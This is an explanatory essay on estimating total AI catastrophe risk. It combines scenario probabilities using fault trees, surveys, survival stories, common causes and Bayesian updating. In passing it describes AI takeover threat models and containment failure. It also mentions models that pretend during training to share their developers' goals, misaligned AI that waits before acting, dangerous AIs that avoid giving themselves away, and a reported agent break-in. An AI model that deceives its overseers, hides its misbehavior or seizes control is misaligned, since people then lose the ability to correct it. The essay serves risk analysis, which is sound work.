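In a different future, an AI agent with a hopeless plan releases an engineered virus in March, and civilization never recovers. In October, other AI systems that had prepared for years seize what is left of the state. Both specialists are right this time, so neither should lower their estimate. The adviser subtracts the overlap once from the sum of their estimates and dates the catastrophe to March.

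One way to tell the two situations apart is to imagine that somebody had prevented one of the events. The virus would still have ended civilization without the October takeover, but preventing the 2034 lockout would have prevented the catastrophe in the version where people could still have taken the systems back. The test is harder to apply if the March virus kills everyone, because the October takeover then never happens. Both stand-alone probabilities still include this future, since each is the chance that a scenario would happen if nothing else came first. The adviser therefore still has to subtract the overlap.

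A total risk estimate can also grow just because someone lists more scenarios, even if the longer list covers no new futures. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Their experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. People judge an event more likely when its description breaks it into parts, and less likely when the description of the alternatives breaks those into parts. With two possibilities, the judged probabilities add up to 100%. With more than two, the judged probabilities of the parts tend to add up to more than that of the whole.

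The adviser could run into this with Ryan Greenblatt's five routes to a takeover. A specialist who gives 10% for takeover when asked once might give 4%, 4%, 3%, 3% and 2% for the separate routes, which add up to 16%. Checking that "takeover" and "no takeover" add up to 100% wouldn't expose the problem, because judgments about two possibilities usually do. *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, reports the same tendency among physicians judging medical cases. But people sometimes lower their estimate of the whole when the listed parts are untypical.

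It isn't obvious that 10% is the better answer, though. The specialist may have forgotten about robot armies until the list brought them up. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. Participants were largely insensitive to what the diagrams left out, which suggests that a short list makes people underestimate whatever is missing from it. They also gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one, which suggests that a long list inflates whatever is on it. A specialist could make both mistakes at once.

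The adviser can ask for the probability of the whole event and of each part, then have the specialist reconcile them. In the takeover example, the total and the sum of the parts differ by 6 points, and the specialist's explanation of that gap is informative. It may also help to ask in how many of 1,000 futures each route succeeds, because *Support Theory* found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. It is uncertain whether that finding applies to an event that has never happened. The specialist should also break up the alternative by listing several ways a takeover could fail.

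### Removing repeated causes with a fault tree

A fault tree makes some of these corrections automatically. The diagram starts with the failure at the top and works backwards through its causes. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, and at an AND gate all are necessary. Nuclear engineers made the method famous with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees for catastrophic failure.

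Suppose a takeover requires developers to miss that their AI has dangerous aims (30%) and AI systems to control enough weapons or factories (40%). Suppose irreversible disempowerment also requires developers to miss those aims, and institutions to hand over their main functions (50%). If the three conditions are independent, takeover has a 12% probability and disempowerment 15%. Adding these gives a combined risk of 27%, and treating the two scenarios as independent gives 25.2%.

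Both totals are too high because the same mistake by the developers appears in both calculations. The expression "(missed AND weapons) OR (missed AND handover)" simplifies to "missed AND (weapons OR handover)". The chance of weapons or handover is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, so the correct total is 30% of 70%, or 21%.

Engineers look for a tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the failure. The two in this tree are missed aims with weapons and missed aims with handover. An added "cyber takeover" scenario that requires missed aims, weapons and an attack on communications contains the first combination. Every future that fits it is already in the total, so the analyst can remove it. This keeps long lists of scenarios from inflating the total, but only for sub-cases whose causes someone has written down.

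Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to AI. In the main scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, it becomes a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold together:

- Such a self-improving takeoff is possible.
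- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Below the second condition, the tree branches into kinds of seed AI. One is a complete emulation of a human brain, which requires scanning a brain, digitizing the scan and simulating the result. Others include an AI of roughly human ability in every respect, a specialist that is good at little except AI research, and a design based on parts of the brain. Barrett and Baum list the other five conditions once, above the branches, instead of repeating them in a separate scenario for each kind.

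That saves work only if the conditions are the same for every kind. A brain emulation might have human motives and be easier to make safe than a novel design, so "attempts to make its goals safe fail" would be a different event in each branch. Barrett and Baum make a similar allowance for review boards, which might stop a large dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerges from the internet. An analyst has to decide whether two boxes with the same label stand for the same event.

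Counting one cause as several independent ones makes the total too high at an OR gate, but can make it far too low at an AND gate. Barrett and Baum divide attempts to give an AI safe goals into mathematical proof, shaping the AI's goals as it improves, and anything else. Each can fail in the same five ways, one of which is interference by an adversary, such as a rogue member of the development team. Suppose that the AI ends up with unsafe goals only if all three attempts fail, that each can fail only through sabotage, and that each has a 10% chance of being sabotaged. If the three acts of sabotage are independent, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.1%. If one rogue employee would sabotage all three, it is 10%.

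The choice of gate can matter just as much. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but they then explain this as a case in which the AI takes off and people also fail to contain it. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, an OR gate would give 75% and an AND gate 25%. They weren't sure which gate was right for some of the safety measures, and labeled those gates "AND/OR?".

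Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities to the tree because they judged the values too uncertain without much more research. The model also covers only one of the adviser's scenarios, and it doesn't count the loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) prefer Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of each event can depend on other events. These handle dependence, shared causes and uncertainty better than fault trees, but they require more skill and many more probabilities. Every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network, so an adviser can start with the simpler fault tree and convert it later.

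### Dividing up a catastrophe that has already happened

A forecaster can also start with the total risk and divide it among scenarios. In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other scenarios" option. One of the five came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two from the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

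The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed much more than these similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey's medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, so they can't be treated as shares of a whole. If three respondents each put 80% on a different one of three scenarios and 10% on each of the other two, every scenario has a median of 10%. The medians then add up to 30%, although each person's answers add up to 100%. In the survey, the median respondent put 50% on the Bostrom scenario and the two Christiano scenarios together, while the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most, so adding them would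 underestimate the combined share. Averages don't have this problem, and they were 15% to 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for the rest.

Requiring each respondent's answers to total 100% keeps them from counting a future twice, but the scenarios can still overlap. A future in which influence-seeking AI systems spread through the economy and one of them then pulls far ahead could fit two of the five descriptions. Two researchers who expected that future could give opposite answers, so some of the disagreement may be about labels. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged limitations in the design, especially this overlap, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

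The definition of the catastrophe may also have been wider than the respondents realized. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war that a safe AI, built in time, would have prevented. The survey's designers agreed that they should have made this clearer, though they doubted it had distorted the results much.

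The survey also doesn't show how large the total risk is. A scenario with a 12.5% share contributes 2.5 percentage points if the adviser thinks the overall risk is 20%, and 0.25 points if the adviser thinks it is 2%. The shares are most useful as a check. In the ten-year example, sudden takeover makes up well over a third of the three scenarios' summed risk, and someone who agreed with the typical survey answer would want to know why its share is so large.

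### Futures that fit no scenario

The most popular option in the survey had no description. Some respondents commented on what they had in mind, and the survey's designers knew of no public write-up for most of those scenarios. Many researchers therefore expect a substantial part of the risk to come from something nobody has yet described in detail.

The reader who answered Christiano with their own estimates set aside 33% for futures outside their categories and applied the estimates to the other 67%. They gave misuse of AI, for instance to make weapons, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They also gave a 60% chance that developers would solve alignment before AI takes over, and a 40% chance that takeover would come first. The probability of a misuse catastrophe is therefore 10% of the 67%, and the probability of takeover is 40% of what remains. The reader's published totals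 were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom from either takeover or misuse, 36% for things going fine, and 33% marked only with question marks.

The question marks stand for the 33% of futures left unclassified, which could turn out well or badly. If all of them turned out well, the risk would stay at 31%, and if all of them turned out badly, it would be 64%. If they were bad as often as the classified futures, the risk would be 31/67, or 46%. The reader called the 33% "Knightian uncertainty", the economists' term for uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. Putting a number on it is a little contradictory, but it is more honest than spreading the 33% over the other categories without saying so.

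Most people probably set aside too little probability for scenarios they haven't listed. Russo and Kolzow (1994) found in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* that when branches are removed from a fault tree, people move only part of the missing probability to the branch for all other causes, when they should move all of it. A forecaster who leaves out a scenario is likely to lose most of its risk, even with a catch-all category. Barrett and Baum include such a category in most parts of their tree, which makes the tree logically complete but doesn't ensure that the category gets enough probability.

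For this reason, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods underestimate the risk. That matters little when comparing two safety measures, but a great deal to an adviser who has to say whether the risk is below some acceptable level. There is no objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogues of attacks, and loss of control has no past cases to learn from.

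The adviser can at least test how much an unlisted scenario would matter. Suppose the ten-year example had a fourth scenario with a hazard of 1% a year from year 1. The independent total would rise from 31.2% to 37.7%, and the upper limit from 35.1% to 44.6%. The lower limit would still be 13.2%, because the new scenario could occur only in futures that already include a takeover. The 1% is invented, but leaving the scenario out amounts to assuming 0%, which is harder to defend.

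### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the problem around. Instead of listing the ways AI could destroy humanity, they list the ways humanity could survive it:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
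- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The forecaster estimates the chance that the technical plateau fails, then the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one did, and so on, and multiplies the four probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where the first head saves everyone. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

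A world might have both scientific barriers and a ban, and someone adding up survival stories would have to work out how often that happens. With this method, it doesn't matter which plateau such a world is counted under, because the second number applies only to worlds where the first plateau has failed. The same conditional questions keep the adviser's ordered list of catastrophes free of overlaps.

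Small disagreements about each story become large ones in the product:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
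| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and they put the risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

They conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. Even someone who thinks the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity must be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%. Calling stories of AI catastrophe speculative doesn't answer this, because stories of survival are speculative too. The figures still can't go straight onto a curve for the next decade, because they cover thousands of years and leave out futures in which AI systems hold political power but let people live largely as they please.

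The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list may be missing a survival story, which would make the estimated risk too high. For example, there could be many superhuman AI systems, most with goals that people wouldn't want, each of which would stop any other that tried to take control. Humanity would survive although AI hadn't plateaued or become aligned, and even if people could no longer disable any of the systems. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as oversight. But if they weren't thinking of such worlds when they estimated the chance of oversight, their estimate is too low, even if their definition of oversight includes those worlds.

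Cappelen and colleagues mention the option of adding a fifth story called "other." With a 30% chance of success, it would reduce the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 4.4%. Dung replies that nobody can estimate the probability of a category made up only of things they haven't thought of. That is a fair point, and it applies equally to unlisted catastrophes, but a rough guess still seems better than zero.

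Dung proposes using both methods. The survival method overestimates the risk when it leaves out survival stories, so it gives an upper limit. The usual method of adding up catastrophes underestimates the risk when it leaves out catastrophes, so it gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is higher than the upper limit, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

That last test can reveal inconsistent estimates. Someone might accept the ten-year example's figures and also give each of the four survival stories a 50% chance for the same period and catastrophes. The survival stories imply a 6.25% risk, but the takeover scenario alone has a 13.2% risk. These estimates conflict however much the scenarios overlap, so the person has to lower their estimate of either the takeover risk or the chance of survival.

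These limits are weaker than the limits on a union. The sum of three probabilities is a true upper limit if the three probabilities are right. Dung's limits also require the forecaster to judge the listed stories accurately, and the experiments behind *Support Theory* give reasons to doubt that. Describing four ways to survive in detail may make survival seem more likely than it is, and describing five ways to be overthrown may do the same for takeover. Each bias works against the effect that Dung relies on, so the upper estimate of takeover could be too low and the lower one too high. Doing both calculations is still worthwhile, because getting similar answers from opposite directions gives a forecaster better grounds for confidence than either calculation alone.

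### Several models and a date for the total

The workshop's participants came to expect that the field will need several risk models rather than one unified model. One reason is that different models suit different questions, such as whether the risk has crossed a threshold or which safeguard would reduce it most. Comparing or averaging models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters already do, also shows how much the answer depends on those assumptions.

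Averaging models is different from combining scenarios. If two models put the risk of a sudden takeover at 10% and 20%, both are estimating the same event, and 15% is a reasonable compromise. If two separate scenarios have risks of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one happens is between 20% and 30%. An adviser who averaged the specialists' original 10%, 8% and 5% would report 7.7%, which is less than the first specialist's figure alone. An adviser who mistook two estimates of the same event for separate scenarios and added them would report too high a risk.

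Barrett and Baum's tree does not include time, the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett assumes the catastrophe has already happened, and the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues run for millennia, so none of their calculations produces a dated curve. Jackson and colleagues describe most current AI risk models as snapshots of one likely course of events against one assumed set of defenses. Modelers could give each event a separate probability for each year, but this would require many more estimates. Even the ten-year example has thirty yearly hazards on each trajectory. It stays manageable only because every scenario has a constant hazard after a single crossing date and the independent totals treat the scenarios as unrelated.

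## Causes the scenarios share

A few conditions raise or lower several of the risks together, such as how fast AI progresses, how hard it is to give AI systems the aims people intend, and how closely developers and governments watch those systems. Statisticians call these common causes. The independent total of 31.2% leaves them out, because it assumes that learning about one scenario would not change the adviser's estimates for the other two.

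### Speed, alignment and oversight

The speed of AI progress is the simplest of the three shared causes. All the scenarios depend on the same capability trajectory, so faster progress tends to give each one more years past its capability threshold before any given date.

The difficulty of alignment is a common cause because developers rely on much the same methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make a technique fail. The three cheapest techniques train a model on human ratings of its answers, on ratings by another AI, or on the judgments of a weaker supervisor. Five conditions threaten all three:

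- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models that behave well in training behave differently outside it.

If one of these conditions holds, a developer that fails with one cheap technique will probably fail with the others, and so will its competitors. The same training failure might then lead one company's AI to do something reckless and another's to prepare a takeover.

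Dung and Mai give a more extreme version of the sabotage example, with ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they share every weakness. Real safeguards are somewhere in between, but the comparison doesn't show where, since it is exploratory and covers only a sample of techniques and conditions. It also found some techniques with different weaknesses. Having two AIs debate in front of a human judge might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, but in 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that used this technique.

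On oversight, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a capability-control gap between what AI can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can monitor, constrain and interrupt. A government that can't tell what its AI systems are doing will struggle to catch a reckless agent or a plot, and it may not notice how dependent it has become on those systems. They add that if essential institutions all use the same models and infrastructure, they may fail at the same time. Neither side of the gap has an agreed measure, so the adviser can at most describe oversight as strong or weak and give each a probability.

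### Fixing the causes, then averaging

Two neighboring basements often flood on the same night. Someone who hears that one has flooded should expect the other to be wet too, because there was probably a storm. Someone who already knows how much rain fell learns much less about the second basement from hearing about the first. If the rainfall explains the whole connection, the two floods are conditionally independent, which means that once the rainfall is known, learning of one flood doesn't change the probability of the other.

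The adviser can treat the AI scenarios the same way:

1. List the common causes and the values that each could take, such as fast or slow progress.
2. Give a probability to every combination of values. Each combination is a possible world.
3. In each world, work out the stand-alone probability of every scenario.
4. Combine the scenarios within each world as if they were independent.
5. Average the results, weighting each world by its probability.

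In symbols, the total risk is

Σ𝒸 P(*c*) [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *F*ᵢ(*c*))],

where *c* is a world, P(*c*) is its probability, and *F*ᵢ(*c*) is the stand-alone probability of scenario *i* in that world. As with a single scenario's curve, the averaging has to come last.

The ten-year example already has one common cause, the choice between the fast and the slow trajectory. The independent total ignored it by averaging each scenario over the trajectories before combining them. Combining them within each trajectory gives the following risks by year 10:

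| Trajectory | Reckless agent | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (probability one half) | 9.6% | 14.9% | 26.5% | 43.4% |
| Slow (probability one half) | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Average | 9.6% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 30.8% |

The total falls only from 31.2% to 30.8%. The shared timeline has little effect here because the reckless agent is equally dangerous on both trajectories, and gradual disempowerment is nearly so. Only sudden takeover depends heavily on speed, and a common cause doesn't change the overlap between scenarios much unless it greatly changes the probability of at least two of them.

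### When alignment is either hard or easy

A variant of the example adds the difficulty of alignment as a second common cause. It assumes a one-in-four chance, on either trajectory, that alignment is hard and every hazard is four times as large: 4% a year for the reckless agent, 8% for gradual disempowerment and 20% for sudden takeover. Otherwise alignment is easy and every hazard is zero. The average hazard in year 1 is still 1%, a quarter of 4%.

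| World | Probability | Reckless agent | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment, fast progress | 12.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 73.8% | 91.1% |
| Hard alignment, slow progress | 12.5% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Easy alignment | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 8.4% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 18.4% |

The separate probabilities add up to 27.9%, and treating them as independent gives 25.4%. The true total is only 18.4%.

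The gap between 25.4% and 18.4% comes entirely from overlap. In 1,000 futures, the separate probabilities add up to about 279 catastrophes, counting each scenario as if no other could come first. If the scenarios were independent, those catastrophes would fall in about 254 different futures. In the variant, they can fall only in the 250 futures where alignment is hard, so they overlap more and only 184 futures contain at least one. For example, a reckless agent's catastrophe and gradual disempowerment both occur in 3.5% of futures, compared with 0.9% if they were independent. Positive dependence therefore lowers the total for given separate probabilities, because more of the catastrophes fall in futures that already contain one.

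The separate probabilities are also lower than in the original example, where sudden takeover had 13.2%, for a similar reason. On the fast trajectory, raising the yearly hazard from 5% to 20% increases the ten-year risk from 26.5% to 73.8%. The hazard is four times as large, but the risk less than triples because a probability can't exceed 100%, so the increase doesn't make up for the three quarters of worlds that now contribute nothing. A little under half of the fall from 31.2% to 18.4% comes from these lower separate probabilities, and the rest comes from the overlap.

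The common cause also changes the shape of the risk curve:

| By the end of | Shared clock only | Shared clock, alignment hard or easy |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Year 4 | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Year 6 | 14.7% | 11.5% |
| Year 8 | 23.3% | 15.7% |
| Year 10 | 30.8% | 18.4% |

The two curves begin together. The second then flattens because catastrophe has already happened in many of the hard worlds, and most of the remaining worlds are safe.

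Like the 13.2% for sudden takeover, the 18.4% is an average over very different cases. The risk is about 74% if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy, so it would be very useful to find out early which is true. In this variant, halving the chance that alignment is hard would halve the total risk, which no measure against a single scenario could do.

The two causes may also be linked, since fast progress leaves researchers less time to solve alignment. Suppose alignment has a 35% chance of being hard on the fast trajectory and 15% on the slow one, so the average is still 25%. The total risk then rises from 18.4% to 20.1%, and the risk of sudden takeover rises from 9.2% to 12.9%. The adviser therefore needs a probability for each combination of causes, because multiplying the separate probabilities of fast progress and hard alignment could give the wrong result.

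The method also relies on the list of causes being complete enough. One test is to ask the takeover specialist to assume that progress is fast and alignment is hard, and then to imagine learning that a reckless agent has nearly caused a catastrophe. If this news would change their takeover estimate, the list is probably missing a cause, such as careless management at one leading company.

### When one scenario's bad world is another's good one

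Some causes make one scenario more likely and another less likely. If AI progresses quickly, it may be able to seize power before most institutions have had time to depend on it. Slow progress gives ministries, firms and courts many years to hand over their work while AI remains too weak to seize power.

The ten-year example doesn't have this feature, because disempowerment becomes feasible earlier on the fast trajectory. But Ryan Greenblatt expects that companies would keep scarce computing power for their own research, which is a reason to consider the reverse. If gradual disempowerment becomes feasible in year 6 on the fast trajectory and in year 3 on the slow one, its separate probability is still 12.3%, because the two trajectories are equally likely. The total becomes 31.5%, slightly more than the 31.2% for independent scenarios.

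In the extreme case, a takeover could happen only on the fast trajectory and disempowerment only on the slow one. No future would then contain both, and the chance of at least one would be the sum of the two probabilities, 25.5%, compared with 23.9% if they were independent. Negative dependence makes simple addition more accurate and means that more of the possible futures contain at least one of the two outcomes. It also makes evidence that AI progress is slowing less reassuring, since that evidence would lower the risk of takeover and raise the risk of disempowerment.

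A model can include both positive and negative dependence between scenarios. If the adviser makes the same swap in the hard-or-easy variant, the total rises from 18.4% to 19.3%, still well below the 25.4% for independent scenarios. Alignment matters more than speed in that variant because it strongly affects all three scenarios.

Alignment could affect the scenarios in opposite directions. AI that reliably does what people ask is unlikely to plot against them, but people will also trust it with more. Ministers will probably be more willing to replace human staff with AI after ten years of excellent service than after catching it lying. If this effect is strong, easy alignment would make gradual disempowerment more likely, and combining the three scenarios as if hard alignment made them all worse would underestimate the total risk.

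### Uncertain inputs in a published model

A published interactive model of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modeling software Analytica, was designed to handle uncertain inputs. It covers one scenario rather than three, but it shows what happens to a risk estimate when the links between those inputs are missing.

The model starts from Carlsmith's six steps. Users can enter their own probability for each step or use those of the researchers who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy in 2022. These reviewers disagreed widely. Their median estimate was a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe, and a few did not give a complete set of answers because they were reluctant to accept the six steps. For each step, the model fits a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers. It then draws repeatedly from all six distributions and multiplies the results. On the resulting curve, about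 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

Without this uncertainty, Carlsmith's own figures give a 5% probability of catastrophe. As the uncertainty about every step grows, the median falls to about 0.75%, but the average hardly changes. The average is the overall probability of catastrophe, so the lower median does not mean the risk is lower.

Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, each with a probability of 50%, so its probability is 25%. Now suppose the true probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median has dropped to 9%, but the average is still 25%. If the forecaster lists things that must go right instead of things that must go wrong, the same uncertainty raises the median risk. An adviser should therefore be suspicious when a risk estimate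 falls only because someone has added uncertainty to a long chain of steps and reported the median.

The average stays put only if the inputs are unrelated. For two uncertain inputs *x* and *y*,

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E means the average and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose that one common cause sets both steps in the small case to 10% or both to 90%. The product is then 1% or 81%, and its average is 41% instead of 25%. The builders of the Analytica model think that the covariances between Carlsmith's steps are probably not zero, but their model leaves them out. If the same pessimistic facts make several steps more likely, the model's risk estimate is too low.

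Ignoring common causes between alternative scenarios overstates the combined risk. Suppose two scenarios each have either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, with both values equally likely. The probability of at least one happening is 75% if the scenarios are unrelated and 59% if one cause sets both chances. The adviser may be ignoring common causes both among the steps in each specialist's chain, which understates each scenario's risk, and when combining the three specialists' estimates. These errors would partly cancel, but they may not cancel exactly.

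The Analytica model also combines Carlsmith's chain with broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom and the analogy between AI and a new species that displaces an old one. The user sets the weight of each. The builders warn that merging different views into one coherent model is very difficult. By some counts, they write, researchers hold as many as five partly overlapping worldviews, with different threat models and often incompatible concepts. Counting the arguments for a conclusion doesn't work either, because they almost always share assumptions.

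The same warning applies to the adviser's specialists. If all three read the same essays on deceptive AI, their agreement that alignment is hard is closer to one opinion than three. If the takeover specialist assumes a 50% chance that alignment is hard while the disempowerment specialist assumes 10%, their figures describe different sets of worlds and can't go into the same table. The adviser can avoid this by asking each specialist only about the hazards in each world, then setting the worlds' probabilities once, with people who work on alignment and on AI progress.

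### What quiet years and bad incidents reveal

When scenarios share a cause, evidence about one of them changes the forecast for the others. In the hard-or-easy variant, only the reckless agent is feasible during the first two years. Suppose those years pass without a catastrophe. If alignment is hard, the chance of this is 0.96², or 92.2%. If it is easy, it is certain. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that alignment is hard is now

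(0.25 × 0.922) / (0.25 × 0.922 + 0.75) = 23.5%.

It was 25% before. The ten-year risk of a sudden takeover falls with it, from 9.2% to 8.7%, although there is no new direct evidence about takeovers.

The change is small because two years without a catastrophe are likely even if alignment is hard. A year without a takeover is weak evidence about the takeover threshold for the same reason. Years without a catastrophe become informative only when one would probably have happened by then if alignment were hard. In the variant, if no catastrophe has happened by the end of year 10, the chance that alignment is hard is only 8.1%. If AI has also visibly followed the fast trajectory, the chance is 2.9%, since a 20% annual hazard would very likely have led to a takeover by then.

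Even that conclusion depends on the hazard being constant. A misaligned AI that could take over might wait for years to improve its odds, as the AIs in titotal's simulation do. The hazard would then be close to zero while the AI prepared and high afterwards, so the years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of safety. Passing a capability threshold without a catastrophe is reassuring to the extent that a dangerous AI would have acted immediately.

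Observed misbehavior can move the estimate much further. How far depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if alignment is hard divided by its probability if alignment is easy. Suppose a forecaster thinks an incident like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 was certain to happen if alignment is hard and had a two-in-three chance if it is easy. The ratio is 1.5, and the chance that alignment is hard rises from 25% to 33%. The ten-year total in the variant rises from 18.4% to 24.5%. About ten years without a reckless-agent catastrophe would bring the chance of hard alignment back down to 25%.

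The 1.5 is invented, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should be above or below 1. Someone who thinks careless testing caused the incident would consider it equally likely in either world and use a ratio close to 1. A very clumsy incident might even be mildly reassuring. A reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the most dangerous AIs would probably be good at not giving themselves away. Discovered incidents are therefore a biased sample of what AI systems do, and the bias is worst in the worlds with the most dangerous AIs.

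For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would most change their forecast that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One was a "warning shot" of administrative disempowerment by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of its population for more than a year. The experts' average forecast of extinction was 17%, and they considered extinction more than twice as likely if the warning shot happened than if it didn't.

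If those answers are right, an early sign of lost influence should also raise an adviser's estimate of a violent outcome, as it would if the two had a common cause. But only four to six experts answered each question, and all the experts in the study were already highly concerned about AI. Their answers could also have another explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the experts may expect society to respond weakly to such an event or have particular trouble recovering from it. In that case the event itself would add to the danger, whereas with a common cause it would only be evidence of a danger that already existed.

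The eight skilled forecasters who rated the questions expected to learn much less. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a forecast, given how likely the event was. The administrative warning shot scored 3.55% of the maximum possible. The highest score was 6.34%, for AI causing large numbers of deaths with an ineffectual response. A dramatic event can score low because it probably won't happen, and forecasters learn very little when it doesn't. The adviser therefore shouldn't expect any one indicator to settle whether alignment is hard.

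### Is one alignment variable too crude?

The hard-or-easy variant assumes that easy alignment removes all the danger. That is doubtful for gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence to AI systems that do exactly what their developers and owners intend. Sienicki and Sienicki also emphasize that unsafe deployment under competition and failures within organizations need not have the same causes as misalignment or require the same safeguards. Better alignment research might do nothing to prevent them.

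The adviser can see how much this matters by keeping the hazard for gradual disempowerment at its original 2% whether alignment is hard or easy, while the other two scenarios still depend on alignment.

| | Disempowerment depends on alignment | Disempowerment does not depend on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by year 10 if alignment is hard | 73.6% | 62.5% |
| Risk by year 10 if alignment is easy | 0% | 12.3% |
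| Total risk | 18.4% | 24.8% |
| Total if the scenarios were independent | 25.4% | 27.0% |

The total rises by more than six points, partly because the separate probability of disempowerment goes from 10.3% to 12.3% and partly because that scenario overlaps less with the others. More than a third of the total now comes from worlds where alignment is easy. In the second version, a one-in-eight chance of losing control within the decade would remain even if alignment were proved easy, whereas in the first version that proof would end the danger.

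The truth is probably between the two columns. Well-aligned systems might warn people that they were becoming dependent, and badly aligned ones might encourage the dependence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many real-world AI risks combine several causes, and that society-wide pressures can amplify the failures of individual systems. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the link with alignment but weaken it.

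A published chain for one scenario won't fill this gap. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes a shorter version of its argument, with three steps instead of six, that also gives about 5%. Both versions leave out catastrophes that don't center on misaligned AI seeking power, such as AI giving power to the wrong people. The Analytica model has the same omission, however carefully it treats the uncertainty in its inputs.

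Calling alignment hard also obscures differences between developers. One careful company might succeed while a hurried competitor releases a dangerous system, and the careful company's AI could then help defend against it. That world is much safer than one where every powerful system is misaligned, though alignment is hard in both.

The independent total also differs from the true one partly because the hazards in the ten-year example take only two extreme values. Suppose instead that they are zero with probability one quarter, unchanged with probability one half, and doubled with probability one quarter. Their average is the same as before, but the total is 28.2%, compared with 30.1% for independent scenarios with the same separate probabilities. The gap shrinks from seven points to two. A forecaster who expects alignment to be moderately difficult, with no sharp divide between safe and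 doomed worlds, can therefore give a total much closer to the independent one without serious error.

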